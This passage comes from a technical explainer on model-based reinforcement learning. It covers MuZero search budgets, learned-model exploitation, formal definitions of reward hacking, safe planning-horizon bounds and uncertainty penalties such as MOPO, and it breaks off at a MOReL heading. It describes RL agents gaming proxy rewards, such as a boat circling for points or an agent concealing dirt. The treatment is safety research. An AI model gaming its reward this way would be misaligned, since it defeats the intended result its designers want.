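Q(s, a) is the average return predicted by earlier simulations that took action a from state s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(s, a) is the policy prior. N(s, a) is the number of visits to the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions from that state. The factor c(s) is 1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652), which stays close to 1.25 until the search has run thousands of simulations. When a simulation reaches an untried action, it adds one new state to the tree, gets a value for it from the network, and updates the averages on the path back to the start. After the search, the agent plays the most visited action. In training, it instead draws an action at random, with probability proportional to a power of its visit count.

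The second term is a bonus for actions with few visits, and the prior multiplies it. Suppose that there are two actions. One has an average return of 0.8 and has received every visit so far. The other is untried, so its Q is zero. If the prior gives the untried action a probability of 20 percent, the search first tries it after about 17 simulations. With a probability of 1 percent, it has to wait for about 3,400. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 50 simulations per decision in Atari and 800 in board games, so at those budgets their search would never have looked at it. (In training, random noise added to the prior at the root makes such actions a little more likely.)

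Two other features of the search limit the damage from a single false prediction. An action's score is averaged over all the simulations that passed through it, and the agent chooses by visit count instead of by highest value. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution to a *regularised* problem, in which the agent maximises value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty matters less as the number of simulations grows, so more search makes a planner with a learned model look further ahead and rely less on the prior.

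### Searching for longer than in training

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero with longer searches than it had used in training. In Go, they trained AlphaZero and MuZero with 800 simulations per move, which takes about 0.1 seconds, and then ran the trained programs with up to 10 seconds of search per move. MuZero matched AlphaZero's perfect-model search at every search time.

This result is impressive because MuZero was trained to predict only five steps ahead. Its learned rules may still have been imperfect. The two programs' networks were trained separately, so MuZero may have had better value estimates that made up for errors in its dynamics. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why MuZero, with a smaller network, slightly surpassed AlphaZero at the training budget. They think each use of the dynamics function may give MuZero a deeper understanding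 of the position.

In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with 50 simulations per decision and tested it on all 57 games with other budgets. The average score rose only slightly with more search, levelled off at around 100 simulations and then dipped a little. Even a single simulation, which means following the policy prior, gave good scores. They suggest that the model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go. They did not run the Atari agents with the real game as the simulator, so the experiment does not show how much of the plateau is due to the model.

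### Putting the real simulator back

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten MuZero agents on each of several tasks, then varied the search budget and replaced the learned model with the environment's own simulator, without changing the policy prior or value function. The seven tasks in this test, which did not include Go, were two Atari games (Ms. Pacman and Hero), a small version of Ms. Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and three control tasks in which a simulated body has to swing up, run or stand.

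The agents scored a median of 4.7 percentage points below their usual level when they used the learned model with 625 simulations instead of the usual 10 to 50. With the real simulator, they scored about 2 points above it. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small, and the median obscures differences between tasks. More search with the learned model helped in Sokoban and the swing-up task, hurt in Minipacman, and had no clear effect in the other four.

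The biggest gain from the real simulator was in Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. Some of that gain is unfair. The ghosts are edible for a limited time, and the agent can't tell when that time will run out because it sees only the last four frames. The simulator contains the timer, so searching with it can reveal this. Hamrick and colleagues warn that no realistic model could match this advantage. An engineer who uses a simulator as the perfect model in such a test should make sure that it doesn't reveal information the agent could never observe.

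Hamrick and colleagues also trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, more search helped very slightly at first, but scores started to fall at 125 simulations. With the simulator, scores rose further and started to fall only at 3,125 simulations.

That second decline is harder to explain, because the simulator predicts every move correctly. The remaining errors are in the value function and the policy prior, which the agent learned on other mazes. Another of their experiments suggests that the value function is the more likely cause. When they replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper, performance collapsed with both the learned model and the simulator.

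In Sokoban, for example, the agent has five actions. A breadth-first search of five steps tries each action once and picks the one that leads to the highest estimated value. This did much worse than following the policy prior without search. The value function was trained on positions from the agent's own play, and an action the agent never takes may lead to a position unlike any of those. Some estimates will be much too high, and the search is likely to pick one of them because it picks the highest. KataGo's misjudgment of rings is the same kind of failure, except that an opponent had to find the errors.

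The breadth-first search lacked the prior, but it also passed the highest value up the tree instead of the average and chose the final action by value instead of by visits. Because it dropped all of MuZero's restraints at once, the test can't isolate the effect of the missing prior. It does show that an exact simulator doesn't protect a planner that relies on its value function everywhere.

### Actions that the agent rarely takes

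If training makes the model accurate only for behaviour the agent has tried, the model's errors should grow as a plan departs from that behaviour. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured this on three tasks: the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, Lunar Lander (in which the agent lands a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout.

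They sampled states from the agent's own play and, for each state, listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, or four in the other two tasks. They compared the reward the model predicted for each sequence with the reward it would actually earn, then sorted the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to grow clearer with more training, perhaps because a well-trained agent varies its behaviour less.

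The model was not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own policy. Its errors were close to zero one or two steps ahead but grew steadily up to the five or ten steps it had trained on. He et al. also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies, and the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. A planner with such a model could not discover the better policy by searching more, because the model does not predict high returns for it.

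They then tested planning with and without the policy prior, using both the learned model and the true one. Without the prior, the search treated all actions as equally promising. Searching the learned model this way worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than searching the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, planning in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by less than planning in the true model did. In Breakout, planning in the learned model never beat the prior.

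These tests are harsher than ordinary use. To isolate the model, He et al. removed the value network and estimated the value of each new state by simulating random actions in the model, for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander. The model had trained on only ten steps at a time, and it predicts the results of random actions badly. MuZero's normal search would probably have done better without its prior than this search did.

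The most direct evidence about the prior comes from Cart Pole. He et al. measured the model's errors on the sequences that the search simulated, and found that they were smaller when the prior guided the search. A good prior mainly saves time when the rules are exact, but with a learned model it also keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model can predict.

The prior can keep the search away from a good action that the agent has seldom tried as easily as from a bad one that the model overrates. It also does not protect against a reward hack that the agent has already found. If circling earns the boat points, the search visits the circling actions often, and training then raises their prior probabilities. The prior therefore comes to favor plan B, although it still discourages plan C, the route through the wall, as long as the agent rarely steers that way.

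### Why Go tolerates more search than Atari

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined the models MuZero learned for five games: 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a board or screen image, so that people can see what the model predicts.

In the board games, the decoded positions followed the real game even over long sequences, with some misplaced or blurred stones. In the Atari games, they were reliable for about five steps, the length used in training. After that, small moving objects such as the ball, the paddle and the ghosts blurred or vanished. A Go board looks simple and changes little with each move. An Atari screen contains far more detail and depends on things it does not show, like the ghosts' timer.

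The search averages many predicted values, so it also matters whether their errors cancel. If each value has an independent random error with standard deviation σ and they all share an error b, the average of n values is wrong by b, give or take σ/√n. More search reduces σ/√n but not b. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that predicted values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and that averaging 15 or 30 of them reduced the error considerably. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors all went in the same direction, though they stayed within a limited range.

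This explanation has a gap. Guei and colleagues measured the errors along games the agent actually played, but a search keeps returning to the branches with the highest predicted values, where overestimates collect. Errors that cancel along played games may therefore not cancel in the part of the tree that decides the move.

Guei and colleagues also measured playing strength directly, using both fewer and more than 400 simulations. More search made the Go and Gomoku agents stronger but made no difference to the Pong agent, which already played almost perfectly. The Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. The researchers trained only one model per game for these tests, with small networks and 16 to 18 simulations per decision, so the exact turning points may not carry over to larger agents.

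Inaccurate models probably explain only part of the difference, because Go also has more to gain from search. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with search and then tested them without it. The 9×9 Go agent kept only 56 percent of its full performance, while the Ms. Pacman, Minipacman and Hero agents kept between 92 and 100 percent. If the prior already plays a game nearly as well as the agent can, extra search can improve its play only slightly and can still make it worse.

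### Searches that keep track of uncertainty

The standard search rule treats a value that the network has good evidence for and one that it has guessed in the same way. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, attach an estimate of uncertainty to every predicted reward and value and pass it up the tree along with the return. The search then replaces Q with

Q(s, a) + β σ(s, a),

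where σ is the average standard deviation of the returns that passed through the action. This average does not shrink as visits accumulate. All the predictions come from the same network, so Oren and colleagues do not assume that their errors cancel.

A positive β makes the search favor uncertain actions. This helped the agents explore and solve versions of Deep Sea, a grid with a single distant reward, that ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero almost never solve. A negative β would make the search avoid uncertain actions, as an engineer worried about model exploitation would want. Oren and colleagues proposed this but did not test it.

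Any such method depends on how well it estimates uncertainty. In *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (2024), planners clearly beat an ordinary neural tree search when they were given the true uncertainty of each estimate, but not when they had to learn it. The best results came from favouring uncertain branches during the search and then choosing a cautious action at the end.

More recent work continues in both directions. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction, and uses the variance to decide which branches to follow and extend. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) defines a set of possible dynamics and rewards and scores each action by the worst case in the set. This could in principle protect against a wrong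 reward as well as a wrong model, but only if the set contains something close to the true dynamics and reward. Domain randomisation is limited by the same condition.

### The missing experiment with a wrong reward

In all the MuZero comparisons, the researchers judged each agent by the same score it was maximising. The comparisons therefore measure errors in the model, the value function and the prior, not reward hacking.

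There seems to be no published experiment that gives a planner a wrong reward and then compares exact with learned dynamics, though one may exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* connects model exploitation and reward hacking in theory. It gives a construction that turns any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking, and a counterexample showing that no such construction works in the other direction. These results establish how the definitions are related, but not which failure a search will run into first.

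*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a grid in which an agent should carry dirt to a bin but can also earn the proxy reward by concealing the dirt it stands on. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that conceals dirt earned a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while one that carries dirt to the bin earned 23.9 and 3.6. Someone could fit a learned model to this grid, run the same tree search with the real rules and with the model, and record the predicted, proxy and true returns at each search budget. With the real rules, any gap between these returns that grew with the search budget would have to come from the reward or the value function. With the learned model, the planner might at first miss the concealment trick and look safer than it is.

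### Setting a search budget

The published results don't offer a safe multiple of the training budget:

| Task | Simulations in training | When more search began to hurt | Multiple of training budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, learned model | 800 | Not by 10 seconds a move | More than 100 | Schrittwieser and colleagues |
| 57 Atari games, learned model | 50 | Slightly, beyond 100 | 2 | Schrittwieser and colleagues |
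| New Minipacman mazes, learned model | 10 | At 125 | About 12 | Hamrick and colleagues |
| New Minipacman mazes, real simulator | 10 | At 3,125 | About 310 | Hamrick and colleagues |
| Breakout and Ms. Pacman, learned model | 18 | In the thousands | More than 50 | Guei and colleagues |

An engineer therefore has to measure the search limit for each agent. The search budget used in training is a sensible place to start, because during training the agent carries out the actions its search selects, and the results correct the model. A much larger search may select actions for which the model was never corrected.

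The test should run the agent in the real environment with no search, with the search budget used in training, and with several larger budgets, each perhaps five times the last. It should include situations absent from the training data, since extra search did the most visible harm on new mazes. Each run should record the search's predicted return, the proxy reward the agent earned, and a separate measure of the intended result. If the predicted return keeps rising while the earned reward falls, the search is exploiting an error in the model or the value function. If the earned reward rises while the intended result falls, the search has found a reward hack that no change to the model will fix.

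When an exact simulator is available, even one too slow for everyday use, the engineer can repeat the test with it and keep everything else the same. If the decline disappears, the learned dynamics caused it, but if it remains, that points to the value function, the prior, or a search too small to overcome their mistakes. The fix would then be to train on more varied situations rather than build a better model.

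The best budget is usually the smallest one whose results are close to the peak. It should be chosen separately for each task, because with the same algorithm, more search helped in Sokoban but hurt in Minipacman. Selecting the budget with the best score makes that score somewhat too high, so the chosen budget needs a fresh set of test runs. Sometimes the best budget will be no search at all. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, agents that searched during training but not afterwards reached a median of 90 percent of full performance. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that spare computing power may be more useful for further training on stored experience.

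A fixed search budget may not suit an agent whose environment keeps changing while it plans. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) trains agents to decide how long to plan. While such an agent plans, it carries out actions it has already committed to, so its search has to start from the state those actions will lead to. The method computes that state with a perfect simulator. A learned model would only give a prediction of it, and the longer the search, the less certain that prediction would be.

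## How far ahead it is safe to plan

A planner's horizon is how far ahead it looks, which is separate from its search budget, the number of futures it examines. Prediction errors add up along a rollout, so a learned model that is accurate enough for planning ten steps ahead may be useless for planning a thousand. Recent theory gives a formula for the longest horizon that a model of known accuracy can support. The theory starts from formal definitions of reward hacking and model exploitation, which also show why a better model fixes model exploitation but not reward hacking.

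### Definitions based on reversed rankings

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare how two reward functions rank policies. Let J_R(π) be the average return of policy π under reward function R. For a given environment and set of policies, R and R\* are *hackable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_R(π′) > J_R(π) and J_R\*(π′) < J_R\*(π).

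Switching from policy π to policy π′ raises the proxy reward R but lowers the intended reward R\*.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it scores the attic above the other two rooms combined, 1 to 0, but the owner prefers the other two rooms, 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it still omits the kitchen, but it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. At worst, it gives equal scores to two sets that the owner values differently.

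*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation in the same way, but keeps the reward fixed and changes the dynamics. The real dynamics T and the learned dynamics T̂ are *exploitable* if there are two policies such that

J_T̂(π′) > J_T̂(π) and J_T(π′) < J_T(π).

In the boat race, the plan to cross the wall scores 20 in the learned model but 0 in reality, while the plan to finish scores 9 in the model and 10 in reality.

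Both definitions are strict enough to count a reversal of a thousandth of a point, or one between two terrible policies that no training would produce. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition that compares the policy optimised for the proxy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the intended reward in the situations the base policy reaches, and hacking occurs only if the optimised policy earns less intended reward than the base policy.

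### Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies to any set of policies with an *open subset*, meaning that the set contains a policy whose action probabilities can change slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set. The theorem also requires that neither model is *trivial*, meaning that neither gives every policy the same return. Under these conditions, the two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies in the same order.

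Suppose that the boat's policy has two adjustable probabilities: x, the chance of taking the inside line at the first buoy, and y, the chance of taking it at the second. The real return rises by 3 points per unit of x and 1 point per unit of y, so its gradient is (3, 1). The learned model swaps these two rates, so the gradient of the predicted return is (1, 3). The model correctly predicts that raising either probability increases the return. But if the engineer raises x by 0.01 and lowers y by 0.02, the real return rises by 0.01 while the predicted return falls by 0.05, so the model ranks the new policy below the old one even though the new one is better.

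A step like this exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions, so avoiding one requires them to point the same way at every policy in the open subset. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so this local agreement implies the same ranking of policies everywhere.

The theorem still applies when the policies considered are restricted to all those whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, or to all those that are nearly deterministic.

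However, the theorem does not show how large the reversals are or whether a planner will encounter them. If the gradients in the boat example are the same everywhere, the best policy is x = y = 1 both in reality and in the model, so a planner that finds it loses nothing. The errors matter if something, such as a limit on fuel, forces the planner to trade x against y.

The theorem also covers reward functions, a case Skalse and colleagues had already proved by another method. If a set of policies contains an open subset, two non-trivial reward functions are hackable on it unless they rank all the policies alike. The cleaning robot's second proxy looked safe only because the robot had to clean a room either every day or never. The proxy has a reversal once the robot can also choose at random. Cleaning only the attic every day earns an average of 1 point a day on the proxy and 1 for the owner.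 Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten earns less on the proxy, 0.9, but more for the owner, 1.9.

This result makes no assumption about the dynamics, so it also applies to agents that plan with exact rules.

### Where the theory treats the failures differently

A policy's return is linear in the reward, so averaging two reward functions averages the returns. Return is not linear in the dynamics, which is why *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* needed a new proof. Suppose that a boat earns 1 point per step until it runs aground, and that γ = 0.9. Its return is 10 if it never runs aground and 1 if it always does so after the first step. Averaging these two dynamics gives a 50 percent chance of running aground after each step, and the return is then about 1.8, not the average of 5.5.

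Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a reward hack. In such a case, the model ranks two policies wrongly. A new reward can be defined for each action in each state as how often the worse policy takes that action there in reality, minus how often the better policy does, with later visits discounted. This reward reverses the real ranking. But the construction never uses the learned model's predictions. It would work for any two policies with different real returns, and it produces a reward that no designer is likely to write. It therefore gives no reason to expect that a cure for reward hacking would also cure model exploitation.

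The reverse construction is sometimes impossible. Suppose, wherever the boat is, the intended reward is 1 point whenever it sounds its horn and the proxy reward is 1 point whenever it flashes its lamp. Always flashing the lamp gets the highest possible proxy reward and no intended reward. No error in the dynamics could produce this failure, because neither reward depends on where the boat goes.

The results for rewards and dynamics also differ when the agent has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that some proxy then always ranks the policies differently from the intended reward without reversing any preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small condition missing from this result. The proof gradually changes the intended reward into its negative. The ranking has to change at some point, and the first change turns a preference into a tie, so the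 reward at that point is a safe proxy. This argument fails for dynamics because they consist of probabilities, which have no negatives.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example in which no such imperfect but safe model exists. There are two states, each with one action that earns a point, and three policies. One policy always earns the point, one never does, and one earns it in only one of the states. Although the guarantee fails here, the agent is safe, because every possible model ranks the three policies in the same order. For an engineer with a short list of policies, the theory matters less than running each policy in reality and comparing the resulting ranking with the model's.

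### A formula for the safe horizon

Small reversals are almost unavoidable, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version of exploitability with a tolerance ε. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the values of the two policies differ by more than ε under each model.

The formula measures the model's error by *total variation*, the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If the boat drifts 10 percent of the time and the model predicts 5 percent, the error is 0.05. Here δ is the largest such error over all states and actions, h is the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), and rewards are assumed to lie between 0 and 1.

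The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, limits how much one policy's return can differ between two models. In its usual form, the limit is h(h−1)δ. For h = 100 and δ = 0.05 this is 495, although no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than all of it. They instead track the share that is still in the right place, which is at least (1−δ)^t after t steps. This gives the limit

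B = h(h−1)δ / (1 + (h−1)δ),

which is 83 in the same example. No smaller limit holds for every pair of models.

The safe horizon follows in a few steps:

1. Suppose that the model reverses two policies and both preferences exceed ε. The two preferences then add up to more than 2ε.
2. Their sum also equals the amount by which the model overrates one policy plus the amount by which it underrates the other. Each amount is at most B, so the sum is at most 2B.
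3. A reversal of this size is therefore possible only if B is greater than ε.
4. Setting B = ε and solving for h gives the longest safe horizon:

H = [ (1+ε) + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The table compares it with a tolerance that grows with the horizon and always equals one eleventh of the highest possible return:

| Largest model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 point | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1/11 of the highest return |
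|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 101 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,001 |

With a fixed tolerance of 1 point, making a model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold, from 11 to 101. But 1 point is 9 percent of the highest return at a horizon of 11 and 1 percent at 101, so the fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows. With a tolerance proportional to the highest return, the same improvement extends the horizon about ninetyfold.

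In a worst-case example, a boat earns 1 point per step in a channel and nothing once it is stranded. Steering left is safe, but steering right strands the boat with a probability of 0.01 at each step. The learned model swaps the effects of left and right, so its planner always steers right. At an effective horizon of 11, the planner earns 10 points instead of 11. At 101, it earns 50.5 instead of 101.

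The agent can lose more than ε. The definition requires both preferences to exceed ε, so it excludes cases where the model rates the worse policy only slightly higher but the real difference is more than ε. Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimised in the model loses at most 2B in reality, which is 2ε at the safe horizon. To limit the loss to 1 point, an engineer should therefore set ε to 0.5, which shortens the safe horizon at δ = 0.01 from 11 to 7.8.

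Rewards beyond the effective horizon also count towards the discounted return. Kearns and Singh show that counting h × ln(h/ε) steps captures this return to within ε, which is about 26 steps for h = 11 and ε = 1. Lobel and Parr's argument about overlapping probability also gives a limit for the many planners that count a fixed number of steps without discounting. With a tolerance of 1 point, such a planner can look 14 steps ahead at δ = 0.01 and 142 steps ahead at δ = 0.0001, provided it adds no value estimate at the end.

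### Why δ is hard to measure

The formula uses the model's largest error over every state and action, however rarely the agent encounters them. The boat's model assigns probability 1 to open water where there is a wall, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only 2. Average error on held-out data doesn't reveal the largest error. Even with unlimited access to the real environment, the engineer would need about 30,000 trials of one action in one state to be 95 percent confident of seeing an event that happens once in 10,000 trials.

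The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, whereas a robot's position is continuous. If a model predicts that a gripper will stop at exactly 5.00 centimetres and the gripper always stops at 5.01, the total variation error is 1, the same as if it had stopped across the room. A usable rule for robots would need an error measure that is small for near misses.

Even when δ is known, it may predict the actual damage poorly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the limit with the largest actual reversal for four pairs of small three-state models, at an effective horizon of 10. Two pairs had no reversal, although their errors were 0.14 and 0.40. The largest reversal was 0.66 points for a pair with an error of 0.81, but 4.35 points for a pair with a smaller error, 0.64. The limit was higher in all four cases, between 5.6 and 8.8 points, because it covers the worst possible arrangement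 of errors and most arrangements are less harmful.

Engineers can measure a world model's average one-step error, but the model with the lowest error may not be the best for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of a world model on TwoRoom, the task of moving between rooms through a door. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst at long-horizon planning, possibly because it led the planner to choose near-maximal actions. The versions also differed in how much history they used, though, and three models are too few to separate these explanations.

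A single horizon for the whole environment also makes poor use of the model where it is accurate. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the total is small. The agent learned its policy more efficiently than agents using the methods it was compared with, but it has to learn these error estimates from experience too.

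### Less data favours a shorter horizon

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) treats a long horizon as a cause of overfitting. If the discount factor γ is 0, the best policy takes the highest immediate reward, and errors in the modelled dynamics can't change that. As γ rises, more policies could be the best one, depending on the dynamics, so an agent planning with a model fitted to little data may pick the wrong one because of noise.

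There is a proven upper limit on the return lost by planning over a shortened horizon with a learned model. If rewards are at most 1, the limit is the true effective horizon minus the planning horizon, plus a term that grows at least as fast as the square of the planning horizon and shrinks as the data increase. The first part is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and the second is the loss from errors in the learned model. The limit is very loose. With a true horizon of 100 and a planning horizon of 3, the first part alone is 97, when the highest possible return is 100. The limit is still useful because it predicts that some intermediate horizon will be best and that more data will lengthen it.

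Jiang and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. They fitted each model to between 5 and 50 recordings of ten random steps each. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the best one for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. The best horizon lengthened with more data in almost every environment. Horizons this short probably worked because each action could lead to any of five states, so its effects faded quickly. An agent that plans only three steps ahead could miss a distant goal.

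A shorter horizon can help even with an exact simulator if the planner can run only a few rollouts, because a search tree built from few rollouts gives only a rough estimate of the future. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, a standard tree search, with an accurate simulator on a task of collecting rock samples. At 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 rollouts, an intermediate depth scored best, and the best depth increased with the number of rollouts.

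They also suggest choosing γ by cross-validation:

1. Split the recorded steps into three parts.
2. Fit a model to two of the parts and find its best policy for each candidate γ.
3. Fit a second model to the remaining part, and use it to score those policies at the true discount factor.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and choose the γ with the best average score.

In their tests, this came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. It requires no new trials, but it can't detect a gap in the recordings. If the boat never approached the wall in the recordings, neither model has any evidence of the wall.

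### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues' *When to Trust Your Model* introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which shortens the rollouts but keeps the task's discount factor. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
2. It fits several neural networks to the stored steps.
3. It picks stored states at random and runs its current policy in the learned model for k steps from each one. These are *branched rollouts*.
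4. It updates the policy on the simulated steps, making 20 to 40 updates for every real step.

Each rollout starts from a state the agent has really visited, so the model can simulate the late stages of a long task without predicting everything that led up to them.

Janner and colleagues first derived a worst-case guarantee for this method. Following it literally would mean setting k = 0, which is not using the model at all. They derived it by assuming the worst about how quickly the model loses accuracy as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. When they measured this rate, it was lower for models trained on more data. With the measured rate in the formula, a positive k can be best if the model is accurate enough.

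On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on those did worse. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance that SAC, a leading method that doesn't use a model, reached in 3 million. Across the tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real returns. If the policies had been exploiting its errors, it would have overestimated them.

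These results support short rollouts, but they do not test the safe-horizon formula, because the rollout length k is not the effective horizon. MBPO's value function still estimates rewards far beyond step k. It builds each estimate on the estimate for the next predicted state, so the model's errors can still accumulate. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) found that short rollouts can make an agent that learns only from recorded data badly overestimate its returns. It instead used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps, which it cut off where the model was uncertain.

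*HaM-World* (2026) tested planners that replan at every step, varying the horizon of the cross-entropy method while keeping the learned model fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, scores on three of the tasks were 9 to 86 percent lower than at the usual 6 steps, and planning took more than three times as long. An engineer can run the same test on any finished model without estimating δ.

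### What a short horizon leaves untouched

A short horizon does not correct a wrong reward. A planner that looks only two steps ahead can still find the arrow-tile hack in the grid version of the boat race. A short horizon may prevent hacks that take longer to set up, like the trip to the CoastRunners lagoon, but these can appear once a better model allows the engineer to lengthen the horizon. Skalse and colleagues suggest restricting the available policies or limiting how hard the agent optimises.

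A short horizon can also make an agent choose badly when both the reward and the model are right. Suppose that running the boat's engine at full power earns 1 extra point now but wrecks the engine 50 steps later, losing 10 points. At an effective horizon of 101, the planner counts that loss as 6.1 points and avoids full power. At a horizon of 11, the safe limit for δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, it counts the loss as 0.09 points and wrecks the engine. If the engineer checks the plan using the same short horizon, the predicted, measured and intended returns all agree, and both brackets are zero.

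The loss from planning over a short horizon depends on the task. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of the reward and the dynamics that limit this loss when the model is accurate. A value function trained on long real runs can help a short-horizon planner account for later harm, but only if similar harm occurred in those runs. The engineer should therefore record the intended result over the whole task, however short the planning horizon is, and repeat the test each time a better model allows a longer horizon.

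## Penalising uncertain predictions, and testing whether that was the problem

An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings gets no new data to correct its model before deployment. The standard safeguard is pessimism, in which the training algorithm estimates where the model may be wrong and assumes that outcomes there are worse than the model predicts. Pessimism raises scores on the usual benchmarks, but an experiment using the true dynamics suggests that it often does so by masking a fault in the value function.

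### How an ensemble signals uncertainty

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights. Training pushes the networks towards the same predictions in situations where there are plenty of recordings. They disagree in situations where there are none, because each prediction there depends largely on the starting weights.

Ni and colleagues give a minimal example with two slot machines. The recordings contain only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time. The predictions of an ensemble trained on these recordings varied little for the first machine and about ten times as much for the second.

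Each network usually predicts a spread as well as an average. The spread represents randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind, which more data will not remove. Disagreement between the networks' averages reflects a lack of data, so collecting more should reduce that disagreement.

### MOPO: a penalty on every uncertain step

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

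r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The model overrates a policy only if, at some steps, it predicts next states that are more valuable than the real ones.
2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 1/(1−γ). A model that misplaces a share u of the probability can therefore overrate the next state by at most u/(1−γ).
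3. The next state counts one step later, so a penalty of γu/(1−γ) at each step cancels the largest possible overestimate. The penalised return is then never higher than the real one.

In the boat race, the learned model predicted 9 points for finishing (plan A), 14 for circling (plan B) and 20 for crossing the wall (plan C). Suppose the penalties total 2 points each for A and B, which are common in the recordings, and 25 for C, which is uncommon. The plans now score 7, 12 and −5, so the planner picks B. The penalty prevents the crash, but the planner now chooses the reward hack, as it did when the model was repaired.

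Yu and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's real return is at least any other policy's real return minus twice that policy's total penalty. For the boat, this guarantees at least 15 − 4 = 11 points of proxy reward. The proof requires u to be at least as large as the model's true error, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true dynamics. In practice, MOPO sets u to the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues say this choice has no theoretical guarantee.

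They also tune λ by hand. With γ = 0.99, the formula would give λ = 99, so misplacing 1 percent of the probability would subtract 0.99 points on a step that can earn at most 1.

The penalty helped a lot when the task differed from the recorded one. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead and changed the reward to favour running at a 30-degree angle. MOPO scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it, while the best recorded run scored 2,312. But on one set of recordings of the one-legged Hopper, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

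### MOReL: a state the agent cannot leave

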